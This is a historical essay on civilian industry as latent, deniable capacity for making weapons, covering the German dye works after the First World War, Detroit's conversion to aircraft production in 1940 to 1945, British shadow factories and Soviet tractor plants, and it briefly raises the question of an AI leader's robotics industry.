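# Civilian industry as latent and deniable capacity to make weapons

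## What latent military capacity is

Latent military capacity is a state's unused ability to produce weapons. It exists in ordinary industry, such as a car factory that could make aircraft parts or a fertiliser plant that could supply explosives. Such industry is dual use, meaning usable for both civilian and military purposes, and its owner can truthfully call it civilian until it is converted. This became a practical problem for treaty-makers after the First World War, when the victors set out to disarm Germany and had to decide what counted as an arsenal.

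### The dye works on the Rhine

Victor Lefebure (1921) argued in *The Riddle of the Rhine* that Germany's dye industry was a chemical arsenal and that disarmament had wrongly left it intact. Lefebure was a British officer who had served with a gas unit on the Western Front, worked as liaison with the French on chemical warfare, and surveyed the German chemical factories after the Armistice. The main German dye firms belonged to a combine, the Interessen Gemeinschaft or I.G. ("community of interests"), and in 1913 Germany made about 135,000 of the world's 163,000 tons of dye.

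During the war the I.G. made Germany's poison gas and a considerable share of its high explosives. Many of the steps in making a war gas were already part of making dyes or drugs at the dye works, so the German government needed very little new organisation. It gave the firms its demands, and the directors chose existing plant to suit each stage. Lefebure wrote that these factories had taken forty years to develop, but many of their plants were producing gas in bulk within forty days, and others within forty hours. At Leverkusen the I.G. converted dye plant to make the explosive TNT in six weeks. Lefebure called one such changeover "practically invisible in operation", because the workers ran the same sheds in nearly the same way as before.

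The forty-day figure calls for some caution, because it matches the forty years a little too neatly and because Lefebure's own production figures show slower work going on beside the quick conversions. To make mustard gas in quantity, the Ludwigshafen works went from twelve units of one type of plant to seventy-two by the Armistice, and from three units of another type to eighteen. The new units copied the old ones, so the firm ran little risk of failure, but they still had to be built. First output came fast, but the large output that matters in a war took longer.

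Lefebure's comparison with the Allies is better evidence. Britain saw in July 1917 that it needed mustard gas and had only to copy a known substance, but large-scale production took more than a year. France achieved it by June 1918, with many casualties among its factory workers. Lefebure attributed the delay to a lack of industrial experience in organic chemistry, the branch that includes dyes and drugs. The comparison somewhat overstates the German advantage, since Germany chose when to introduce the weapon and had prepared for it. Even so, the difference in speed is hard to explain without the dye industry.

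Lefebure thought inspectors had almost no chance of catching a conversion in peacetime. Leverkusen had twenty huge blocks, and a single block of finished products might be making a hundred compounds at once, each in several stages. When one official mission asked to see the plant for a particular photographic chemical, the guides showed it a building full of assorted equipment and explained that the firm avoided plant that could make only one product. An inspector would have had to run chemical tests at every stage and dig into the firm's commercial secrets. In most cases he would still have found nothing, because a country with such an industry could wait until war broke out before making any gas. Lefebure thought guns and tanks would be easier to detect, because they needed special parts and special factories, which an inspector could hope to find.

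Lefebure did not accuse the I.G. of planning a war, but he thought its monopoly was a menace however innocent its directors might be, so the remedy had to act on the industry itself. He wanted the Allies to use their existing powers under the Treaty of Versailles to destroy the German plants that exceeded civilian need, and to build up and protect dye industries of their own. Dye output outside Germany had roughly tripled between 1913 and 1918, which he thought removed the economic case for sparing the surplus German plants. Building up Allied dye industries would spread the ability to make gas rather than reduce it, so that no single country could surprise the others with gas.

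In December 1921, The Spectator's reviewer of Lefebure's *The Riddle of the Rhine* liked the idea of a British dye industry but rejected demolishing Germany's. The reviewer wrote that, by the same logic, the Allies ought to destroy the German steel works, which might one day make guns to shell London. Lefebure had a partial answer, since he believed inspectors could find a gun factory. It is harder to answer the reviewer's other objection, that Germany had lost the war despite having every advantage in gas, including surprise.

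The remedy also served commercial interests. Lefebure had become associated with the dye trade while writing the book, and he said so in the preface, adding that the charge of selfishness should count only if it defeated the argument. Kathryn Steen's *A Tariff to Dye For* describes how the Tariff of 1922 protected the young American industry with particularly high rates. These interests are a reason to look for other witnesses, and there are some. *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, published by The Trench, a website on chemical arms control, recounts that a subcommittee of experts at the Washington Naval Conference concluded in January 1922 that governments could neither supervise research into war gases nor restrict the manufacture of gases with large peacetime uses. The American experts on it were not neutral, since they favoured unrestricted gas warfare. But Sir Robert Borden, a Canadian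 delegate who supported a ban on using gas, also thought it impossible in practice to stop peacetime preparations for making it.

### Four distinctions

The dye works were latent capacity, as distinct from a stockpile, which consists of existing weapons that an inspector can count. The Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany about half a million shells, and Lefebure calculated that the I.G., at its wartime rate, could fill them all with explosive in less than two days. The limit on the stock was therefore a poor guide to what Germany could have a few months into a war. Article 8 of the League of Nations Covenant partly addressed this problem by obliging members to exchange information on "such of their industries as are adaptable to warlike purposes", but it gave nobody the power to check.

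Concealment means keeping others from knowing that a capacity or activity exists. Deniability means having a believable civilian explanation for a capacity that others can see. Concealment requires secrecy about buildings, purchases and people, and one defector or photograph can end it. The Rhine factories stood in plain view, but they were deniable because they had real customers for their dye around the world. A government can combine concealment and deniability, as Germany did when it rearmed between the wars.

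Hedging is deliberately keeping the option to build a weapon without building it. Ariel Levite, writing about nuclear weapons, places it between pursuing the bomb and giving up the pursuit. A country can own industry that could make weapons without hedging, since it may have a large chemical sector only to meet civilian demand for products such as paint. Outsiders have to infer whether it intends to keep a weapons option, and one clue is capacity beyond any civilian demand. Lefebure applied this test to Germany's nitrogen plants, which could supply fertiliser or explosives, and put their capacity at above 400,000 tons a year, compared with German consumption of about 222,500 tons in 1913. This excess was weak evidence of hedging, because Germany had built much of the capacity for a war that was now over, and its firms had strong commercial reasons to keep the plants and export the surplus.

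A state that hedges may want others to know what it could build, because secret capacity cannot deter anyone. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* treats the ability to build a bomb as less than a substitute for assembled weapons, but still a possible source of influence and instability. Widely known capacity may also invite a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A government therefore cannot fully use the same factories both to deter its rivals and to surprise them.

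Breakout is an open or sudden move from latent capacity to actual weapons. In a slow build-up, the state adds weapons, or the means to make them, in small steps over years. This gives rivals more time than a breakout, which alarms them at once, but no clear event to respond to. Speed and secrecy are separate matters. In *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, James Acton (2014) used the word "sneak-out" for a secret route to the bomb, which he thought the greater worry in Iran's case.

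### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that a country is hiding military capacity inside civilian industry may mean any of the following:

- Nobody knows of the capacity. In February 1915, two months before the first German chlorine attack, a member of the House of Commons was weighing the national importance of dyes against that of lead pencils.
- Rivals know of the capacity but cannot prove its purpose. An inspector at Leverkusen in 1920 could have walked through every block without learning whether the firm meant to make gas there again.
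- Rivals suspect the purpose, but the capacity breaks no rule. Japan can make the fissile material for a nuclear bomb, as War on the Rocks notes in an article on latent deterrence, and it holds that ability openly and lawfully.

These claims fail in different ways. A satellite photograph or a trade directory can refute the claim that nobody knows. It does nothing to establish purpose, for which a rival would need orders, plans or a talkative official. And where no rule forbids the capacity, even good evidence of purpose gives the rival a grievance and no legal remedy. The Washington treaty of 1922 illustrates this last position. Its text condemned the use of poison gas in war and left the manufacture alone, so a signatory could have owned as many convertible dye works as it liked. (The treaty never took effect.)

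Writers tend to move from the modest claims to the dramatic one, as Lefebure did. He showed at length that inspectors could not establish what a dye works was for, but he also described the chemical threat as "utterly unsuspected" by the people it menaced. That may have been fair in 1914. By the time he wrote, a British mission under Harold Hartley had toured the factories and reported on them, and Lefebure himself was about to publish their monthly tonnages. The capacity was known by then, but its purpose still could not be proved, which was a serious enough problem.

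A small workshop can stay secret, but a large industry needs power, materials, workers and customers, all of which leave traces. An owner who wants enough capacity for a major war will therefore usually have to rely on deniability, which means operating the industry openly while denying that it has a military purpose.

### Why nearly every large economy has some

The idea of latent military capacity extends beyond dye-making. Lefebure wrote as though dye-making were a special case, and perhaps it was in how quickly its plants could be converted. Klaus Knorr's *The War Potential of Nations* (1956) studied the latent military strength of whole countries and defined war potential as "all the relevant elements of military strength other than the armed forces themselves". It has three parts: economic capacity, the will to fight, and the administrative skill to turn resources into forces. The dye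 works show why administrative skill matters. Britain had able chemists in 1917, but its organisation for turning laboratory results into large-scale production was slow and kept changing, whereas the I.G. could begin with a meeting of its directors.

By this definition, any country with steel, chemicals, engineers and a functioning government has war potential, whatever it intends. Knorr's later encyclopedia entry, *Military Power Potential*, cites the economist Arthur Pigou's calculation that by the early twentieth century industrial nations could divert about half of their productive capacity to war. Most of the weapons that decided both world wars were made after the wars began. Germany, which went to war in September 1939, made only a fifth as many combat munitions that year as it did in 1944.

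Nearly every country has latent capacity, so it is more useful to ask how much particular industries could make, how fast, and how visibly. Combining everything into one score does not help much, and Knorr doubted that anyone could do it, since factories, morale and administrative competence have no common unit.

How much latent military capacity a civilian plant has depends on its convertibility, the share of its machines, workers, suppliers and know-how that its owner can reuse to make weapons. Knorr made the same point about whole economies, which have more military potential when their civilian products are closer to what armed forces need and their workers and machines can switch more easily to military production.

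Speed can be measured by conversion time and warning time. Conversion time runs from the decision to convert until weapons leave the plant in useful numbers. Warning time runs from when a rival notices the conversion until the output matters in war. Suppose a conversion takes twelve months and its output matters as soon as it arrives. A rival has ten months to respond if it notices in the second month, but only one if it notices in the eleventh, so even a slow conversion can come as a surprise. Speed also matters to the owner, because unmobilised potential is worthless in a war that ends before the factories have changed over. For this reason, many analysts called war potential obsolete after nuclear weapons arrived, though Knorr held that it still counted in arms races and in long non-nuclear conflicts.

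The visibility of latent military capacity depends partly on distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It also depends on integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, because inspecting a widely used technology exposes many secrets.

Knorr and Lefebure differ on whether outsiders would notice a country preparing its industry for war. Knorr observed that starting to mobilise shows a nation's intentions and can itself act as a threat. If that holds generally, deniability lasts only until conversion begins, and rivals get at least some warning. Lefebure believed that a dye works could be converted without anyone outside noticing. Both can be right about their own cases, because calling up soldiers and rationing steel reveals a country's intentions, while a chemical plant can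 change its product unnoticed. Whether a newer industry could convert unnoticed depends on what its conversion would involve.

The same questions apply to an AI leader, the state or company with the most capable AI systems by a margin that matters. Could it build civilian robotics and manufacturing whose military potential stayed hidden, or at least deniable, until it converted them? If rivals could see the capacity but not prove its purpose, would they have enough warning time to respond?

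## What carried over from cars to weapons in Detroit, 1940 to 1945

The American car industry is the best-documented test of whether civilian industry can convert to making weapons, because people argued in public about how much of it could convert and later learned the answer. In 1940 the industry made cars and trucks worth about $3 billion and war goods worth about $142 million, most of which were also vehicles. From February 1942 it made no passenger cars, and by the summer of 1944 car firms were building more than two-thirds of America's aircraft engines. It is hard to separate what the old industry contributed from what the government built alongside it.

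### Reuther's 500 planes a day

In December 1940 Walter Reuther, who headed the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers union, proposed that the car industry build 500 fighters a day. The industry would use idle plant and start after six months of preparation, without cutting car production. German bombers were attacking London, and Reuther reckoned that a new aircraft factory needed at least eighteen months to begin work.

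Reuther's text, in *Reuther Plan; FDR Library and National Archives Files* (1940), rests mainly on a count of unused capacity. Car makers worked hard for a few months each year, then slowed down or closed. Reuther put the industry's potential at 8 million cars a year, about twice what it made. Nash could have built its year's output in 49½ working days, and Dodge could have built its own in 111. Even at the height of the season, Chevrolet made 347 engines an hour but had capacity for 470. Its Detroit forge, running at 60 per cent of capacity, could supply the forgings for 500 aircraft engines a day as well as those for a million cars. Skilled workers were idle too. The Fisher Body tool shop in Detroit, the largest in the world, had employed 1,400 toolmakers at that year's peak and had 175 left in mid-December.

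Much of this slack was seasonal, so it would be available all year only if the firms spread car production evenly over twelve months, as Reuther wanted. He also wanted them to delay their new models for six months, which would free 12,000 to 15,000 skilled mechanics to make tools and dies for aircraft. A board of nine, with equal numbers from government, management and labour, would share out the parts among the plants. Reuther argued that car and aircraft engines have the same basic parts, which manufacturers shape on the same basic machines with different tooling. General Motors was already making parts for its Allison aircraft engine on retooled Cadillac machinery.

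Reuther made the case on national radio on 28 December. By January the union's researchers had collected seventeen objections, which survive with the broadcast in Reuther (1940), *Speeches; Aircraft Production*. Officials and journalists said that the country lacked the machine tools and aluminium, and that the plants already had major defence jobs. A car engine produced about 100 horsepower, while a combat engine had to produce well over 1,000 and be as light as possible. Car makers' forging hammers struck with a force of 12,000 pounds, but aircraft parts needed 40,000. Business Week pointed out that machining took only a small share of the hours needed to build a plane, so idle machines would contribute little.

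The aluminium objection was sound. The union blamed any shortage on the people in charge of aluminium production, which may have been fair but did not solve the problem. According to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the air force's official history, shortages of aluminium parts were holding up three important aircraft types by early 1941, and the problem lasted until the summer of 1943. Machine tools were also scarce until the end of 1942, but that was a reason to reuse the ones Detroit had. The objection that the plants were already busy with defence work was the weakest of the three, given how little the industry delivered in 1940.

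The official history *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, also from The Army Air Forces in World War II, criticized the plan on different grounds, concluding that Reuther had chosen the wrong product. The air forces were short of bombers and could get enough fighters elsewhere. Building one fighter in such numbers would also have meant freezing a 1940 design while combat aircraft were changing every few months. Reuther said the plan could be adapted to bombers, but the figure of 500 a day had caught everyone's attention. The government dropped the plan by the end of January 1941.

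Reuther got a second hearing on 31 March 1942, when he debated the plan with C. E. Wilson, the president of General Motors, in front of about a hundred journalists. According to the transcript, *Debate; Reuther Plan* (1942), Wilson conceded that the industry had had some surplus capacity but insisted Reuther had overstated it. Wilson said the armed forces needed 35 to 40 types of aircraft, that Reuther had never specified the engine or the size of the plane, and that very few of General Motors' large presses could make aircraft parts. Reuther replied that he had just gone through a list of the machines in Ford's new aircraft-engine plant, and that retooled car machinery could have done the work of 85 per cent of them.

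Joseph Geschelin, a technical editor who knew the plants, then asked from the floor whether Reuther was comparing the machines themselves or only their names. Geschelin said the lathe used for a Chevrolet crankshaft was different from the one used for the crankshaft of an Allison aircraft engine. Reuther agreed that crankshaft lathes belonged to the other 15 per cent, because an aircraft crankshaft was too big to turn on a lathe made for car crankshafts.

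*Conversion for War* (Geschelin, 1942), published two months earlier, lists 93 machining operations for the connecting rod of an Allison engine and 25 for that of a Cadillac. The crankshafts take 80 and 62 operations, respectively. The Allison cylinder block has 17 pieces, while the Cadillac's is a single block. Even if a shop could do all 93 operations on its old machines, each as quickly as before, it would make only about a quarter as many rods. Operation counts do not capture everything, however. The counts for the two crankshafts are fairly close, yet the crankshaft lathe was the machine that Reuther had to give up.

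### What the car makers reused and what they built

During the argument over the plan, the car companies said that only 10 or 15 per cent of their machine tools could make munitions. Union leaders and the machine-tool makers said 50 per cent. By June 1942 about 66 per cent were on war work, and *The Army Air Forces in World War II* concludes that the companies had understated how much they could convert. They had a motive, since their sales were the best since 1929. But the 66 per cent includes machines making trucks and other army goods, so it does not show that Reuther was right about aircraft.

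The car plants' old machines were also not enough for the aircraft programme. Machinery and equipment took 61 per cent of the money spent on plants for the Army Air Forces, and buildings 35 per cent, so the car plants Geschelin described, which converted with virtually no new machine tools, cannot have been typical of the programme. Converting a car-engine factory to full production of aircraft engines took about 23 months on average, no less than building a new engine plant, because the special machinery took as long to make as a new factory took to build.

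Car makers reused few of their own buildings for aircraft before Pearl Harbor. In October 1940 the Army Air Corps judged that car factories lacked the space and clearance to assemble large planes without extensive alterations. The factories were better suited to making engines, but most firms, including Ford, Buick, Studebaker and Chevrolet, still built new plants for them. Packard instead made the Rolls-Royce Merlin engine in a disused Detroit factory. Dodge's engine plant in Chicago, begun after Pearl Harbor, cost $173 million and had as much floor space as the entire American aircraft-engine industry had at the start of 1941.

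The government felt obliged to offer new plants because no car company would give up its own production lines while its competitors went on selling cars, so all this construction does not show that the old buildings were useless. General Echols of the Air Corps complained that General Motors, Ford and Chrysler were insisting on new facilities when smaller car firms such as Willys-Overland and Graham-Paige had idle ones. The companies were also spending mostly public money, as the government paid 89 per cent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. The three big car makers received more than $922 million for aircraft work. If the government had been able to order conversion in 1940, it would probably have built less.

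Skilled people carried over better than buildings did. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* credits the car industry with supplying managers and engineers first and machinery and facilities "to a lesser extent". The aircraft firms lacked managers and engineers most. The five leading airframe makers grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 five years later, with only a small core of experienced managers to build on. Detroit also had more than 25,000 toolmakers, draftsmen and related craftsmen at the peak of its tooling season, by Reuther's count. They made dies and fixtures for new car models every year, so they could make them for a new product.

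Production workers' skills carried over less well, and the firms had to train them for new kinds of work. The economic historian Alexander Field argues that skills tied to particular civilian goods lost much of their value when the products changed. This loss of skills mattered less because the new assembly methods needed fewer all-round craftsmen. Factories could hire people with no experience, including large numbers of women, as long as there were enough skilled workers to supervise them.

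Through 1940 and well into 1941, aircraft firms had trouble finding subcontractors, because many of the most suitable small companies had valued customers in the car industry and saw no reason to gamble on munitions. Once the government cut civilian production, they had little choice but to take the work. Subcontractors eventually made about 30 per cent of the country's airframe weight, and *The Army Air Forces in World War II* attributes nearly all of that to the car industry. Chrysler and Hudson made bomber sections, Briggs, which had stamped car bodies, made gun turrets, and the Frigidaire division of General Motors made propellers.

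Production methods may have been Detroit's largest contribution, and Geschelin thought so at the time. Before 1940 mechanics built each plane in one place, adjusting the parts as they went. Car makers divided a product into subassemblies, made interchangeable parts with specialised precision tools, and assembled them on a moving line. As aircraft firms took up these methods, the labour needed for each plane fell steeply. *The Production Record* gives 35,400 man-hours for a Boeing B-17 bomber in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later. Some of that fall would have come from Boeing's growing practice at building the same aircraft.

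The methods also had to change. A car maker could keep a model fixed for a year, but air crews wanted more armour, more range or different radios within weeks of meeting the enemy. The air force let the production lines run and had the finished planes altered elsewhere. It opened 28 modification centres during the war, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Know-how also flowed into Detroit. When Ford began making Pratt & Whitney engines, Time reported that Ford had largely adopted Pratt & Whitney's production methods, and that the aircraft firm's men were in Detroit "both to teach and to learn".

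How much could be made in converted plants depended on the weapon. In *Arsenal in Transition*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, Chad Wanek (2026) found that military trucks, jeeps and small miscellaneous goods came mostly from converted plants, while munitions needed entirely new plants and tanks and aircraft needed a mixture of the two. This fits Knorr's point about similar products. Chrysler even powered a tank by joining several car engines together. Reuther called this solution a technical abortion, but it spared the company from designing a new engine.

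Small factories mostly made parts. In *Converting Industry* (1942), the record of a War Production Board conference, one speaker listed a maker of orange squeezers that had switched to gauges and a maker of hair curlers that had switched to aircraft clamps. Neither had become an arms factory that would worry an enemy, since their output was useful only because other companies were building the aircraft.

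### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti in Michigan, was the most ambitious attempt to build whole aircraft by car methods. In the autumn of 1940 the Air Corps wanted more B-24 heavy bombers than their designer, Consolidated, could make. The Air Corps at first asked Ford only for parts, 100 sets a month, which Consolidated and Douglas would assemble in Texas and Oklahoma.

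Ford broke ground at Willow Run in the spring of 1941. In May President Roosevelt approved a national target of 500 four-engine bombers a month, and the planners roughly tripled the size of the plant. Ford now had to make 150 sets of parts and 200 complete bombers every month, although it had no recent experience of building aircraft.

At the debate in March 1942, Wilson cited the plant as an example of practical planning, saying it was complete and would soon be in quantity production. Ford delivered its first complete B-24s that September. By the end of 1943 it had delivered about 1,300, an average of about 80 a month when the plan was 200, along with sets of parts for the other two firms. In September 1943 the air force's Materiel Command lost hope in the schedule and suggested that the government take over the management. The War Department rejected the idea and put heavy pressure on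 Ford.

Some of the causes were outside Ford's control. At some point between 1940 and 1943, almost every large aircraft maker blamed its delays on a lack of machine tools, and aluminium was scarce for most of that time. Workers left so often that in 1942 the industry had to hire 2,100 people to gain 1,000. Military demands for design changes also interrupted production everywhere.

But Ford was later than most other airframe makers, which faced the same shortages, so its own approach must explain part of the delay. Ford set up a complete assembly-line organisation from the start, while older firms expanded lines that already worked. According to *The Production Record*, Ford had great difficulty adapting car methods to airframes and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had first sought.

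The method succeeded in 1944. Ford's Willow Run plant delivered 428 B-24s that August, or one an hour on a schedule of sixteen hours a day, six days a week. It produced more airframe weight that year than any other plant in the country, and its best monthly output was half that of the whole German airframe industry in its peak month.

New American aircraft assembly plants took an average of eighteen months from the start of construction to their first acceptable plane, and thirty-one months to reach full operation. Willow Run delivered its first plane after about seventeen months, so Ford was no slower than average at learning to make one. Its output peaked some forty months after ground-breaking. Peak output is a stricter test than full operation, but the gap is still wide. Ford fell behind when it had to make bombers in quantity, which was supposed to be its strength.

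Willow Run is weak evidence that a car factory can become a bomber factory, because the government paid for a new building and filled it with equipment for one aircraft. Ford contributed its managers, its toolmakers and its experience of organising a very large plant. These eventually proved very valuable, though some aircraft makers wondered whether they could have got the same result sooner and for less money. The official historians still thought the air force had been right to back Ford, since the aircraft firms could not have expanded enough by themselves.

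The case for conversion is stronger for engines, where the civilian and military products were more alike. Car companies built well over half of all the aircraft engines made in America between July 1940 and August 1945, and perhaps two-thirds of those for combat planes, but even these engines came largely from new plants.

### How efficient was it?

Alexander Field (2025) argues in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that manufacturing productivity fell, although historians have often described the wartime record as a production miracle. Field calculates that total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) in manufacturing declined by 1.4 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948, after growing by about 3 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941.

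This is compatible with the falling hours per bomber. Field imagines an economy that makes only heavy bombers. It builds B-24s, and the cost of each one falls as the workers gain practice. It then stops production to replace its specialised machine tools and begins building the larger B-29, whose cost starts much higher and then falls too. Productivity rises while either bomber is in production, but it may fall over the whole period, depending on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth.

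Field's explanation is that the war forced sudden and radical changes in what factories made, and that most of what they learned applied to one product. Shortages, hoarding and stop-start production made matters worse in 1942. Hugh Rockoff, in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, finds the argument persuasive, while the economist Robert Gordon remains sceptical. The wartime figures are shaky because bombers had no market price. Field therefore relies more on comparing 1941 with 1948, although that comparison includes the disruption of converting back to peacetime goods.

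If Field is right, the car industry's general ability to organise production carried over to weapons, but most of its detailed experience did not. That would also explain why competent people found the changeover so laborious. The conversion was still not a military failure, because a government at war will accept a good deal of inefficiency to get weapons, and the United States got almost 300,000 military aircraft. Wanek, citing *Arsenal of Democracy*, Charles Hyde's 2013 history of the wartime car industry, lists tanks, guns, ammunition and amphibious vehicles among the industry's products, along with the trucks and aircraft parts.

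### A conversion that everyone could see

The United States did not try to hide any of this. Network radio broadcast Reuther's plan, and the press printed the value of Ford's engine contract and the month when production might begin. In August 1941 the government and the industry agreed to cut car production by 43.4 per cent over the coming year, mainly to save metals. After Pearl Harbor, the War Production Board halted production of passenger cars and light trucks from the end of January 1942.

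Two weeks later the Board invited the editors of the business press to Washington to ask for their help persuading manufacturers to convert. Its chairman, Donald Nelson, told them that a machine gun was worth more than a typewriter, and the Board published the transcript. When Reuther and Wilson met in March, the moderator could rule out questions that touched on military secrets. The censors protected details of weapons but let journalists report that the largest manufacturing industry in the country had switched to making them.

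The government had good reasons to be open about the conversion, since it needed thousands of firms to look for war work and the public to go without cars. A government with more control over its companies could have said much less, but it would still have had trouble concealing a conversion of this size. Before the war the car industry used 18 per cent of the country's steel and half of its rubber, and millions of people bought what it made. A foreign attaché could have learned of the conversion from the lack of new cars for sale.

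Reuther's original scheme would have been harder to spot if the industry could really have built fighters from spare capacity while selling as many cars as before, because there would have been no empty showrooms to reveal it. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* doubts that so large a programme was possible without cutting car production, and the metal shortages of 1941 support that view. Something similar did happen on a smaller scale. Vehicles and vehicle parts, which needed little or no conversion, made up more than 70 per cent of the industry's munitions in 1940 and more than 56 per cent in 1941, and the firms made them while car production was still rising.

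## How long conversion takes and how preparation shortens it

Detroit's carmakers did most of their designing, tooling and training after the orders arrived. A government that expects a war can do much of this work in peacetime, while the factory keeps making civilian goods. How long conversion then takes depends on how much of the work is already done.

### The steps of a conversion

A factory first needs a finished weapon design. Rolls-Royce lacked one in 1936 and 1937, when repeated changes to its new Merlin aircraft engine delayed production by several months. Ritchie concludes in *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41* that the firm could expand output quickly only once the design had settled. Sometimes a manufacturer can change the design to suit the plant. A speaker at the War Production Board's conference in February 1942 described a maker of handbag frames who wanted to produce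 a loading device for a rapid-fire gun. The design required a casting, but the firm had no machines to mill or grind one, so it redesigned the device in pressed steel. The new version weighed half as much and worked in tests.

Tooling tends to take longest when the weapon is complicated. It includes machine tools and the jigs, fixtures and gauges that hold and measure each part, and a 1942 tank had more than 30,000 parts. Hornby (1958), in *Factories and Plant*, part of the British official history of the war, judged machine tools by far the greatest difficulty in setting up new aircraft-engine factories. American car makers avoided some of the wait by making their first tanks largely in their own tool rooms while they rearranged the main plant, but the tool rooms could make only a few tanks, far fewer than an army needed.

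Workers can retrain quickly for a single task. Car-body welders, for example, needed three to six weeks to qualify on the stainless steel in aircraft exhausts. But somebody has to teach the new firms. By early 1942, some of the first American arms contractors had so many visitors to train that they asked whether they were supposed to train or produce.

A car maker depends on other industries for some inputs, such as explosives, guidance parts and special metals. Rolls-Royce scrapped 65 per cent of the cylinder-head castings for the first version of the Merlin, because casting them took highly skilled founders and did not suit large quantities. New foundry methods helped cut the scrap rate to 12 per cent by October 1937. The problem is worse for modern missiles. Army Recognition's *General Motors and Lockheed explore missile parts production* lists structural parts, casings and power components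 among what a Patriot interceptor needs, but notes that the seekers, rocket motors and energetic materials remain work for specialists.

After these steps, production can begin, but reaching full output may take as long again. Lockheed Martin delivered 620 Patriot interceptors in 2025. In January, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced an agreement to raise its annual capacity to 2,000. The company hopes to reach that level by the end of 2030, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon, Lockheed Martin announce plans to triple PAC-3 production* (2026). The increase would take almost five years even though the company already has the design, the workers and a running production line.

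A government can do a good deal of this without changing the civilian production line. It can finish the design, draw, make and store the tools, train a core of supervisors at an existing arms factory, and stockpile explosives and electronics. Rolls-Royce proposed part of such a scheme after the Air Ministry asked at the end of 1936 how it could get 10,000 engines a year in a war. For about £100,000, the firm would have bought spare machine tools, jigs and patterns and kept them for an emergency. An official objected that several car firms would be free to help in wartime anyway, and the plan went no further. The climb to full output is much harder to complete in advance because people learn most of the necessary skills by making the weapon, though a small pilot line can give them a start.

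### Britain's shadow factories

In 1936 the British government announced that firms from outside the aircraft industry would run new aircraft and engine plants, which became known as shadow factories. The state paid for and owned the first plants, and car makers managed them for a fee. In the first engine scheme, five car makers each made different parts of the Bristol Mercury engine. Austin made crankshafts, for example, and Rover made pistons and valves, while Austin and the Bristol company assembled and tested the complete engines. Because the plants were new, the firms could keep making cars in their existing ones.

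Bristol supplied drawings and manuals covering every stage of manufacture, and the car makers' staff trained beside Bristol's own workers. The firms installed some machines before the builders had finished, so that people could practise and test the jigs. The work still went slowly. In March 1936 Bristol had completed only experimental drawings of the version the car makers were to produce. In February 1937 Humber, which made the engine's blower, had received 210 of the 3,000 jig and tool drawings it needed. By the end of that year its delays threatened the output of the whole group.

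All the firms reached the target rate in October 1938, 23 months after they received authority to produce the first 2,000 engines and 31 months after Bristol agreed to the general plan. The group produced 42 engines in June 1938, 340 in June 1939 and 747 in June 1940. Later engine factories followed a similar timetable. Hornby found that even the largest began production within two years of agreement on a site, usually reached three-quarters of the planned rate a year after that, and reached the full rate in just under three years altogether.

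Shadow firms built only 12 per cent of Britain's aircraft during the war, but more than 45 per cent of its heavy bombers. The 12 per cent excludes the largest shadow factory, at Castle Bromwich. The car maker Lord Nuffield's organisation planned the factory in 1938 to build Spitfire fighters, but the government handed it to the arms firm Vickers in May 1940, when production was about to begin. In 1943, when Spitfire output peaked, the factory built 70 per cent of them.

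Most of this was new construction for military use under civilian managers, so it is better evidence of the value of preparation than of how easily a car factory can be converted. Some cases were closer to conversion. In 1938 English Electric offered the aircraft programme 400,000 square feet of existing floor and 2,000 workers at its Preston works, and it later built Halifax bombers there. The Cheetah, an engine for training aircraft, was one of the few engines that a car factory could make with little more than added balancing equipment. Rover eventually supplied a third of the peak output without a new factory. The Cheetah was much less demanding to make than a Merlin, which is presumably why a car plant could take it on so easily.

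A government that prepares years ahead also has to guess which weapon it will want. The first shadow group therefore chose general-purpose machines like Bristol's over faster ones that could make only one part, and this helped when the Air Ministry added a second engine in 1939. The Air Ministry also insisted on many general-purpose machines at the aircraft-engine firm Napier's plant near Liverpool, so that it could make any engine. That plant delivered nothing until 1942, and its engines each took far more labour than any other type. The remote site was partly to blame, but the general-purpose machines clearly contributed.

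In February 1937 a minister gave Parliament the names of the firms and their fees, and Hansard (1937) printed them. A foreign government could learn from the published record that Austin and Rootes would be making airframes as well as engines.

### Soviet tractor plants and reserve capacity

The Soviet Union built more of its preparation into civilian plants. In January 1930 Mikhail Tukhachevsky, then commander of the Leningrad military district, proposed using the growing tractor and car industries to supply tens of thousands of tanks in a year of war. Stalin at first dismissed this as "red militarism" and later apologised. During the 1930s planners gave civilian factories wartime production targets, and some factories had to keep floor space, machines and materials in reserve for use only in war.

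The Soviet tractor plants at Stalingrad and Chelyabinsk opened in 1930 and 1933. In 1940 the government ordered the Stalingrad plant to start building the T-34 medium tank. The plant missed its target for that year but made about 1,250 in 1941. Chelyabinsk had barely started on heavy tanks when Germany invaded in June 1941. It began making tanks in large numbers after the government moved machinery and staff there from the Kirov works in Leningrad and a tank-engine factory in Kharkov. By the end of the war it had made about 18,000 tanks and self-propelled guns.

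In the summer of 1942 the Chelyabinsk tractor plant switched to the T-34 in a little over a month. This is a poor guide to how fast a tractor plant can convert, because by then the plant was full of experienced tank makers changing from one tank to another. The Stalingrad tractor plant is a better test, and the first year there went badly even though planners had intended the plant for war work from early on.

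Detroit's engine plants took only about 23 months to reach full production without advance preparation, so Britain and the Soviet Union gained more by starting early than by converting faster.

Reserve capacity was also expensive. A factory that keeps a hall empty for tank production has paid for a building that earns nothing, and its machines grow old. The Soviet government could order its factories to accept this, and kept doing so long after 1945. A private company would need a subsidy, and outsiders might then learn from its accounts what the empty hall was for.

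### The learning curve

Workers and managers get better at making a weapon as they make more of it. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, described how the labour per aircraft falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubles. If the fall is 20 per cent, the second unit takes 80 per cent of the labour of the first, the fourth takes 64 per cent and the eighth about 51 per cent. The 1,024th, after ten doublings, takes about 11 per cent. At this rate, the *n*th unit takes *n*^−0.32 times the labour of the first.

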